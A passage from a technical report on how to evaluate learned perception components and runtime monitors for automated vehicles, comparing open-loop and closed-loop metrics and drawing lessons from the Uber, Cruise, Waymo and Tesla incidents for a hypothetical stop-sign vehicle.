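Avoiding collisions may still matter despite the weak result, because all eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with driving scores. The planner with the best collision score came fifth in driving, and leaving it out would raise the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for 0.45 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The driving scores are also noisy. According to Wang and colleagues, the same planner can differ by about 5 points between runs, and most published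 scores come from a single run.

The driving score also mixes safety with progress. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50. In the version used for displacement error, driving too slowly also carries a factor of 0.7. The version used for the composite score reports speed separately, but an unfinished route still lowers the result. Part of any correlation between progress and the driving score therefore comes from how the score is defined.

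In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) made 82 variants of one driving policy by changing its size, inputs and training time, and by switching off random parts of some networks. Each variant drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. One earlier metric, which sorts steering commands into left, straight and right and counts disagreements with the expert, had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score. Another, which counts steering errors above a tenth of the expert's angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

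They think part of the problem is that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over all frames reveals little about dangerous moments. They therefore gave more weight to errors in frames where the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the model several times on the same frame, each time with different parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much its outputs varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69, which is 0.08 above the best earlier metric. Using several separately trained models to estimate uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.80.

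Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in driving scores unexplained. Aich and colleagues also optimised the metric's weights, so a test on models not used to set them would be stricter. They also tried the idea on small robot vehicles. On short courses with traffic lights and crossing toys, the weighted error best predicted every result. On longer outdoor routes, it best predicted success, but the unweighted error was a better predictor of the driving score.

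Guo and colleagues saved 20 copies of their planner at different stages of training and tested each in open and closed loop. The copies with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, although those with better progress scores drove better. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the recorded traffic cannot react, but they did not test the explanation. A team that used the collision score to decide when to stop training could have chosen one of the copies that drove worse.

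### Sixteen detectors behind one planner

The strongest evidence for open-loop tests comes from perception. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained eight types of laser-scanner detector and saved a version of each after 36 and 72 hours of training. They drove 36 CARLA routes with each of the 16 detectors, using the same simulated vehicle, tracker and learned planner.

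Average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The correlations with collisions are given without their signs, since a better detector should have fewer collisions. The nuScenes Detection Score had slightly stronger correlations, 0.85 and 0.91. It counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, and also measures errors in size, heading and speed. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955.

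Scores based on how far detection errors changed the planner's path did worse, with correlations of at most 0.78. This is surprising, since such scores seem closer to what matters. Schreier and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on them alone. Their results also suggest that average precision, despite its faults as a safety requirement, can be useful for choosing between detectors. Scoring a detector took about four minutes, compared with three days for the driving test.

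The studies differ in what they varied and in where the open-loop scores came from:

| Study | What varied | Source of the open-loop score | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whole planners from different teams | Separate recordings | −0.36 to 0.90, depending on the metric |
| Aich and colleagues | Variants of one driving policy | Recordings of an expert driver | 0.22 to 0.80, depending on the metric |
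| Guo and colleagues | Training stages of one planner | Recordings of an expert driver | Negative for collision scores |
| Schreier and colleagues | Only the detector | The same drives as the closed-loop result | 0.70 to 0.85, depending on the metric |

Schreier and colleagues changed one part and kept everything else fixed. They also scored each detector on frames from its own drives, so the frames included any odd positions its errors had led the vehicle into. This removes a main cause of disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the drive could also influence the score, for example if a collision left the vehicle stuck in front of an easily detected object.

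Detection is also easier to score than planning, since a safe path need not match the recorded one. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites research that attributes the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to two problems: the model sees different inputs when it drives, and the score does not measure the real objective. Results from Aich and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues show that using variants of one model does not remove these problems.

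Ranking detectors within a fixed vehicle is therefore much easier than predicting how safe a new vehicle will be. If the engineers of the stop-sign vehicle have five candidate detectors and a finished planner, they can reasonably use an open-loop score to discard the worst three. They should compare the remaining two in the closed loop, and repeat the comparison if the planner changes. Schreier and colleagues state that their result may not hold for other planners. Their vehicle received lane and traffic-light information directly from the simulator, so the experiment tested the detection of road users but not of signs or signals.

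A high correlation can show that detector A leads to fewer collisions than detector B, but it does not establish how safe either one is, because both may still cause far too many collisions.

### Weighing perception errors by their consequences

An open-loop test can be more informative if it gives more weight to errors that would force the vehicle to act. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculate how hard a vehicle would have to brake because of each error. For a missed object, they take the highest deceleration needed while the detector was missing it. For a phantom object, they multiply the average braking it would cause by how long it lasts. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

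For a stop sign, the first calculation amounts to solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for the deceleration, with *R* as the distance to the stop line:

*a* = *v*² / 2(*R* − *vt*)

At 60 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, the fast car must brake at 2.7 metres per second squared if the detector finds the sign at 60 metres, 4.0 at 43 metres and 6.4 at 30 metres. Kaul and colleagues class a miss as critical from 4 and imminent above 6. On this scale, missing the sign in a few early frames causes no problem, but missing it until 30 metres forces an emergency stop, a difference that recall per frame does not measure.

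Kaul and colleagues applied their metrics to three perception systems on two public sets of recorded drives. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. On one dataset, one system produced about 40,000 phantom cars and another about 36,000, but the first system's phantom cars would have caused a third less unnecessary braking because they didn't last as long. The order reversed on the other dataset, so the ranking depends on the roads and recordings.

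The calculation still lacks feedback. In the most extreme case, a phantom scored 200 metres per second, equivalent to cutting the vehicle's speed by 720 km/h. A real car would have stopped long before that, but the recorded car drove on and the calculated braking kept accumulating.

The metrics also overstate how many errors are dangerous. They include any object that could reach the vehicle within five seconds, even if a lane boundary or road edge separates them. On one dataset, about 90 percent of the missed cars classed as critical were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth investigating but say they cannot replace closed-loop safety tests. For the stop-sign vehicle, engineers could use the metrics to pick the worst late detections from thousands of hours of recordings and recreate them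 in a simulator.

*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) weights hidden road users in a similar way. Its risk score increases with relative speed, decreases with the square of distance, and accumulates for as long as something blocks the view. A car that stays hidden behind a parked lorry near the stop sign would count for more than a distant one hidden briefly.

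Developers can also train a detector on the consequences of its errors. Fan and colleagues let a camera-based detector drive a simulated car and penalised detection errors that led the car to break any of four rules, which covered collisions, distance to other vehicles, unnecessary braking and lack of progress. In clear weather, this detector was better than one trained only to match the correct labels at finding vehicles in the car's own lane, with an accuracy of 0.84 compared with 0.54, but worse at finding other objects, at 0.58 compared with 0.66.

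The difference was greater in fog, which was not part of this training for either detector. The rule-trained detector had a total violation score of 129, compared with 479 for the other, and its accuracy in the car's own lane was 0.63, compared with 0.25. This is promising for a hazard like the stop-sign vehicle's. However, Fan and colleagues used the same four rules for training and scoring, and they do not report the spread across repeated runs. The rule-trained detector still missed or misread more than a third of the objects in the car's lane, so the car would need another protection in fog.

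### The limits of simulators

A closed-loop result applies to the simulated world. CARLA draws its scenes with a game engine, and *LaWanle* warns that a policy can overfit to such images and to a small number of scripted scenes. It instead favours scenes reconstructed from recordings of real drives, where software renders the view from wherever the vehicle has gone. These images look more real, but the software has to invent any view that the original camera didn't capture. Guan and colleagues say that developers must check the rendered images and the behaviour of simulated road users separately.

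Simulated roads can also be too easy. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA does not simulate uneven surfaces such as brick roads and potholes, which they say have a major effect on real-world driving. Testing a stop-sign detector only on smooth simulated roads would not show how it performs when the camera shakes.

Scoring rules can also introduce errors. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines the comfort score in Bench2Drive, whose thresholds came from expert driving sampled ten times a second. If another test program samples at a different rate without adjusting the calculation, the same braking could pass in one and fail in the other. Comfort can also conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues found that the smoother versions of their planner did worse in the closed loop, probably because many hazards in Bench2Drive require sudden braking.

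An overall score may hide a choice that matters for safety. In simulated motorway roadworks, *WorkIng* (2026) compared two planners whose driving scores differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One made more progress by driving aggressively, while the other committed proportionally fewer violations. An assessor of the stop-sign vehicle should therefore ask how many signs it ran and how many unnecessary stops it made, as well as for the overall score.

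Benchmarks are also far too short to measure how often rare failures occur. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are about 150 metres each, or 33 kilometres in total. Even if every route had a stop sign and the vehicle halted at all of them, the result would only show with 95 percent confidence that it runs fewer than about 1.4 percent of signs, and the limit derived earlier was 0.2 percent. More runs would help only if the signs, roads and weather varied as they do in the town where the vehicle will operate.

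Engineers can learn more from a simulator by changing one thing at a time. They can run the same approach to a stop sign with a clean sign and a muddy one, then add fog, delay or a car behind, and record when the vehicle first fails to stop. The results will show which condition caused the failure and which part responded too late, but they will not give a failure rate for real roads.

### When the component is most of the driving software

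An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a path or a steering command, so the component includes detection, tracking and planning. Guan and colleagues note that many of these models still contain recognisable parts, such as a map of free space or a list of objects. Developers call them end-to-end because they train the parts together for the final driving task.

Closed-loop testing can expose failures that an open-loop score hides. Guo and colleagues report that AD-MLP, a model that uses no perception, predicted the recorded paths in nuScenes exceptionally well. About three quarters of that dataset is simple straight driving. In the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, the same model completed no routes successfully.

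A similar shortcut could let a model pass a stop-sign test without using the sign. In a recording, the human driver begins to brake before reaching the sign, so a model that receives the car's speed could learn to predict a stop because the car is already slowing down. It would score well on recordings of junctions. When the model drives the car itself, no human brakes first, so it might never begin to slow.

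A requirement such as "find the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres" is difficult to apply to a model that has no separate detector. Even if the model displays a box around the sign, the planned path may not depend on the box. The requirement has to describe the car's behaviour instead, for example that it stops before the line at 99.8 percent of stop signs on dry roads. Only a closed-loop test can check this, so the component's test becomes almost the same as the vehicle's.

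Faults are also harder to trace in an end-to-end model. If the stop-sign vehicle fails to stop, engineers can check the detector's output, the tracker's list and the planner's command in turn, but Guan and colleagues say that joint training can make it unclear which part of a model caused a failure. Repairs are harder too, because retraining an end-to-end model to recognise one unusual sign could change how it steers, and engineers would then have to repeat tests unrelated to signs.

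Developers can limit these problems by keeping some interfaces fixed. Guan and colleagues point out that a model trained end-to-end can still output candidate paths, free space or estimates of its own uncertainty. A separate program could then reject a path that crosses the stop line without stopping, provided the program gets the line's location from another source, such as a map. If the program relies on the same model to find the stop sign, it will accept the path whenever the model misses the sign.

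Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking and other filters can mask a planner's weaknesses, and they want developers to report what triggers such a filter and how often it intervenes. If a vehicle stops at all 220 signs in a closed-loop test, but emergency braking stopped it at 40 of them, the driving model may have failed to stop in time at as many as 40 signs. A supplier that sells the model without the filter cannot claim the vehicle's result for the model.

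## Checking the analysis against crashes and fleet failures

A simulator contains only the situations that engineers thought of putting into it. Crashes and service failures on real roads can show what they left out, provided investigators have reconstructed the sequence of events. For each event, someone reviewing the analysis of the stop-sign vehicle can ask:

- Would a component rating have shown the problem?
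- Would a claim in the style of AMLAS or UL 4600 have covered it?
- Which mitigation did the operator rely on, and did it work?

Hindsight makes it easy to say that AMLAS or UL 4600 would have covered a problem, especially in the oldest case here. That crash happened in 2018, two years before the first edition of UL 4600, so both documents could have been written with it in mind.

### Uber: a changing label and a delayed brake

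On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own cameras, radar, laser scanner and driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the vehicle's approach from its data.

| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave the woman | Predicted path and response |
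|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
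| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from what objects of that kind usually do. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions. It therefore treated the woman as standing still after most changes, and then as travelling along the next lane like a car or cyclist. The software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking.

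The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

Uber had also deliberately delayed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a situation called for braking beyond the limits, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, it braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely.

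Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Braking could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, but only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 50 or 55. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20, which would have brought the impact speed below 40 km/h.

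The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software drove, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

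The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

A component rating would probably have looked good, because the sensors reported no faults and one unusual pedestrian barely affects a detector's average score. Even an Integration Readiness Level could have been high, since the labels reached the tracker correctly. AMLAS comes closer to the problem, because the log of predicted errors in its 2021 version should lead someone to ask what happens when a label changes. UL 4600 gives no credit for human supervision, so a safety case under it would have had to explain what else would stop the car.

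The stop-sign vehicle could fail in a similar way. Suppose its detector switches between "stop sign" and "other sign" every two frames, and its tracker restarts at each change. If the tracker needs three matching frames in a row, it will never confirm the sign, even though the detector finds it in every frame. A one-second delay like Uber's would also lengthen the fast car's stopping distance from 43 to 60 metres, the limit of its camera's range for signs.

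### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the event for the company. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives the sequence:

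1. The other car, one car length ahead in the next lane, hit the woman. The taxi's sensors detected this collision.
2. The taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too.
3. Its laser scanner lost sight of her. Its left wheel ran over her, and it stopped.
4. The software took the frontal impact for a side collision and chose to pull over to the kerb instead of staying where it was.
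5. The taxi moved forward about 6 metres at 12 km/h and dragged her underneath.

Cruise confirms in its own statement that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Exponent also found that the software failed to locate the woman and got the taxi's own position wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason for it to move over. Fox Business reports that the woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

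Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The avoidable harm came from its fallback, which was to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision because it clears the road, but the taxi selected this response based on output from a perception system that had just lost track of a person.

A rating of the detector would have been poor evidence here, because ordinary road images seldom show legs beside a wheel. A rating of the pull-over manoeuvre could have been misleading, because engineers could have tested it hundreds of times with nobody under the car. NTSB notes that US federal guidance from 2017 already listed fallback and behaviour after a crash among 12 safety elements, although it gave little detail on how to achieve them. A UL 4600 argument about degraded modes would need a specific claim to cover this event, such as that the vehicle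 does not move after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath or in front of it.

A later Waymo collision near a school in Santa Monica shows one alternative. NTSB reports that the taxi was travelling at 27 km/h when it braked and hit a child, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote employee called the emergency services and only later directed the taxi to the kerb. The child, who had minor injuries, had run out between queued cars, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. This procedure separates the immediate stop from the decision to clear the road, though one case can't show that it is safe.

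### Waymo: a fleet that asked for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected 130,000 customers. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before crossing.

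Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many taxis requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and taxis waited in already congested streets. Waymo paused its service and told the fleet to pull over and park.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but it may have counted stoppages as vehicles. People had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and taxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny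 in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they waited 53 minutes at least once.

Invented figures can illustrate how such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 taxis share ten remote employees, who each take a minute to answer a question and so can answer 600 an hour between them. On a normal day, each taxi sends a question once every five hours. The employees then receive 200 questions an hour, and hardly any taxi has to wait.

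In a power cut, each taxi sends another question after 30 minutes of driving. The employees now answer 600 questions an hour without a break, so each of the 1,000 taxis gets an answer every 100 minutes and stands still for 70 of them. At any moment, about 700 taxis are stationary in the road, though none has a fault.

No rating of a single vehicle could have shown this failure, because it depends on the number of vehicles and employees. The 7,000 crossings would even have supported a high rating. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

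AMLAS would not have covered the backlog either, since its claim concerns one learned component. Under UL 4600, the remote centre is part of the item because the vehicle relies on it. A developer could still write the argument for one vehicle making one request, so the claim needs to state how many vehicles may make requests in the same hour. In a related comment for Stanford CIS, a law school centre, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some taxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if each vehicle is treated as independent.

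Waymo says remote confirmation had worked in smaller outages. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that cellular networks also failed in this one, so the outage both increased requests for confirmation and made them harder to answer. Waymo's remedy is to tell its vehicles about regional outages so that they can cross intersections with fewer requests. This reduces the load on remote employees but leaves more decisions to the software.

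The Cruise taxi caused harm by moving again after it stopped, whereas the Waymo taxis caused it by not moving. The stop-sign vehicle stays where it has stopped, so it would not have dragged the pedestrian, but it could have blocked the ambulance.

### Waymo: a wrong answer from the human backup

In another failure, from 2026, an automated vehicle stopped correctly, but a person's wrong answer led it to continue. US drivers must wait while a school bus has its stop arms extended and red lights flashing for children to get on or off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo taxi that stopped for such a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The taxi sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the taxi drove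 past the extended stop arms, but nobody was hurt.

A rating of the taxi's perception would not have revealed this failure, because the perception was good enough to make the taxi stop and the fault was in the mitigation. A developer might argue that UL 4600's exclusion of human supervision does not cover an employee who only answers a question. The safety case would then need evidence of how often the answers are wrong. Suppose a vehicle asks about one bus in ten, and employees answer wrongly one time in 50. The vehicle will pass one bus in 500 because of wrong answers alone, the same rate at which the stop-sign vehicle may miss signs from all causes together.

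Some taxis also passed a bus because, after stopping for it, they set off again too early. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report also mentions features meant to keep the taxis from holding up priority vehicles, so two rules may have conflicted.

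Waymo changed the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its taxis now did better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district still reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March. Both statements can be true, because police do not issue a citation for every incident and schools close in summer. In a safety case, a developer's claim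 to have fixed a failure therefore needs its own evidence, including results from the road after the change.

### Tesla: a visibility monitor that stayed silent

Tesla's cars have the real system most like the stop-sign vehicle's monitor. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software that detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warns the driver.

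NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The inquiry has moved slowly:

- 28 November 2023: the fatal crash.
- 27 June 2024: Tesla reports it to NHTSA, and starts work on an update to the monitor the next day.
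- 17 October 2024: NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation.
- 18 March 2026: NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million, up from 2.4 million.
- 2 July 2026: NHTSA asks Tesla for more information.
- 6 August 2026: NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records.

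By early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the inquiry nor announced a recall. By Tesla's own analysis, its update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it probably would not have changed the other six.

A readiness scale could rate this monitor at the top level simply because it runs in millions of cars. The nine crashes cast doubt on both claims that the 2021 version of AMLAS calls for, one about detecting dangerous errors and the other about responding to them. The response depends on the driver, who may not know that the cameras can no longer see the road. Here the driver was waiting for the monitor's alert, so the two were not independent protections.

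Any assessor of a monitor could use the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asks how often the monitor was right and wrong, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. It asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, then to warn the driver, and then to disengage. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether efforts to reduce false alarms made the monitor miss more real hazards.

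### Why these cases give no rates

Investigators study events that caused harm or drew attention. If the stop-sign vehicle runs a sign at an empty junction, there may be no record. School-bus incidents are easier to find because many buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, including those driven by people. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, so the incident can't show whether Waymo's taxis are better or worse than human drivers.

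Even good records of a failure usually omit how many times the same situation ended well. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB does report that Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. One crash in 50,000 trips is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million. The data don't fully justify even that range, since the route is of interest only because the crash happened there.

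Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor gave a timely warning in fog, and crash reports do not include successful warnings. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions limit what the public can learn from federal records. Senator Markey's office (2026) complains in a letter of dangerous gaps in the regulator's data on automated vehicles. Companies can also withhold the figures that matter most. At the hearing on the power cut, Waymo declined to say how many remote employees it had for each vehicle.

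Replaying a crash with repaired software gives only limited reassurance. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. But Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so the result doesn't show that the repair works for other pedestrians who are hard for the software to classify.

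### Failure types to look for

Crashes and fleet failures are most useful for finding gaps in the analysis. One confirmed event proves that a type of failure can happen, so an analysis that doesn't cover that type is incomplete, however rare the failure may be.

| Failure type | What happened | Question for the stop-sign vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Uber's tracker discarded an object's history when its label changed | Does the tracker keep a sign whose label changes between frames? |
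| Timing | Uber's software held back braking for a second; Tesla's alerts came too late or not at all | After every delay, including the monitor's, is there still room to stop? |
| Fallback that causes harm | Cruise's taxi pulled over with a person underneath | Who could be hurt when the vehicle stops, stays put or moves off again? |
| Shared demand across a fleet | Waymo's taxis asked for confirmation faster than employees could answer | How many vehicles could need help in the same hour? |
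| Human backup | Uber's operator looked away; Waymo's employee gave a wrong answer; Tesla's drivers may not have known they were needed | What happens if the person is inattentive, uninformed or wrong? |

The question about shared demand reveals a gap in the stop-sign vehicle's analysis, which counted 100 in-lane stops across the fleet on a foggy day but did not cover who would move the vehicles afterwards. If five crews each need half an hour per vehicle, they can clear ten an hour, and the last vehicle will stand in the road for ten hours. The question about human backup reveals another gap, because someone must decide when a stopped vehicle may drive on. A crew member who restarts it while the fog is still thick would undo the monitor's protection.

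## Measuring what a runtime monitor contributes

Tesla's visibility monitor raised its alarm too late or not at all in the crashes that US regulators reviewed. Before deployment, the engineers of the stop-sign vehicle need to measure how many of the detector's dangerous misses their own monitor catches, how early it catches them, and how often it stops the car unnecessarily.

### What each kind of monitor can catch

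The simplest monitors check whether an image resembles those in the detector's training set. They may measure its contrast, noise or brightness and raise an alarm when a value is outside the normal range. The stop-sign vehicle's visibility monitor is similar. More elaborate monitors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image poorly, the image is probably unlike those in the training set. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) mentions an earlier monitor that combines this technique with object detection for automated emergency braking.

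Checks for unfamiliar inputs respond to fog, darkness and faulty pixels. Ferreira and colleagues say that simple image measurements miss subtler changes, such as a new type of object. An autoencoder is more likely to detect them, but it may learn different features from the detector it monitors. If the detector misses a clean sign in a clear image, the image contains nothing unusual for either check to flag. Ferreira and colleagues therefore consider input checks effective when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the component is reliable inside it.

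Other monitors estimate the model's uncertainty, as Aich and colleagues did, by comparing several runs with random parts of the model switched off or several separately trained models. They raise an alarm when the outputs disagree. This can catch a half-hidden sign that one run detects and another does not. It fails when all the runs make the same mistake, which is likely if no training image showed a sign with that kind of damage. The method can also overlook missed objects, because the monitor has no uncertainty to report when the detector draws no box, unless it also examines weak detections below the usual threshold. According to Ferreira and colleagues, provably accurate estimates take too long to compute while a vehicle is moving, and the faster approximations may be unreliable.

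Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with other information available to the system. A monitor that compares successive frames can flag an object that keeps appearing and disappearing, or a label that keeps changing, as one did before Uber's crash in Tempe. But it won't flag a sign that the detector misses in every frame, because the output stays consistent. A laser scanner can show that nothing stands where the detector reports a sign. It is less useful for confirming what a sign means. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple sensors can check geometry but not purely semantic tasks such as classification. A second camera could reveal a miss caused by dirt on the first lens, but fog would affect both cameras.

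*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural network's output against the known dimensions of a runway. The network locates runway features in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The monitor adapts a method from satellite navigation that tests whether a set of measurements can all be right. It flags the features if they do not fit the runway within their estimated uncertainty. A map of stop signs could provide a similar check on the road, but the stop-sign vehicle does not have one.

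Forecasting monitors predict whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement, for example by leaving its lane. They can ignore a detection error that makes no difference and respond to a series of small errors that together push the vehicle off course. But they need a way to measure how close the vehicle is to breaking the requirement. The stop-sign vehicle could calculate how hard it must brake to stop at the line, but only if it has the line's location. If the detector has missed the sign, a monitor that relies on the detector's output would predict no problem.

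These methods have no settled ranking. Ferreira and colleagues describe conflicting experimental results and different ways of testing. They also cite a comparison in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers. A team could combine several monitors, but it would still need to test the combination on its own vehicle.

### Why detection accuracy misleads

Many studies test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with altered ones and counting how many of the altered images it rejects. This measures the wrong thing if the detector handles some altered images well and fails on some ordinary ones. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues show how large this mismatch can be. They trained a small network to classify photographs, changed the brightness of the test images and compared two simple monitors,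 one using features from inside the classifier and the other using features from an autoencoder.

The autoencoder monitor was much better at recognising altered images. But Guerin and colleagues' figures imply that it rejected 57 percent of the images the classifier got wrong and 45 percent of those it got right, which is only a little better than rejecting images at random. The monitor that used the classifier's own features rejected 23 percent of both groups, no better than chance. The researchers built these monitors to illustrate the scoring, so other monitors may do better. A supplier's claim that a monitor detects 95 percent of unfamiliar images is still no reason to believe that it detects 95 percent of errors.

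Counting the classifier's errors instead is better, but it treats every error as equally harmful. A monitor that catches nine errors in ten could still miss most of the dangerous ones. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 speed limit is more serious than mistaking a 30 speed limit for a 20.

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, also depends on how often dangerous situations occur in the test. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 99 percent of dangerous situations and 1 percent of safe ones. If half the test situations are dangerous, 99 percent of its alarms will be justified. If only one in 10,000 situations on the road is dangerous, about 1 percent of the same monitor's alarms will be justified there.

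Scoring monitors by the share of error frames they catch can also rank a useless monitor far above a useful one, because the score ignores when the alarm is raised. The fast car needs 43 metres to stop, and its camera takes 36 frames over the last 60 metres before a sign. If the detector misses the sign in all 36, a monitor that raises an alarm only in the last 18 frames catches half of the errors, but its first alarm comes 30 metres from the line and the car stops 13 metres past it. A monitor that raises an alarm in a single frame at 50 metres catches only 3 percent of the errors, but the car stops 7 metres before the line.

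### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

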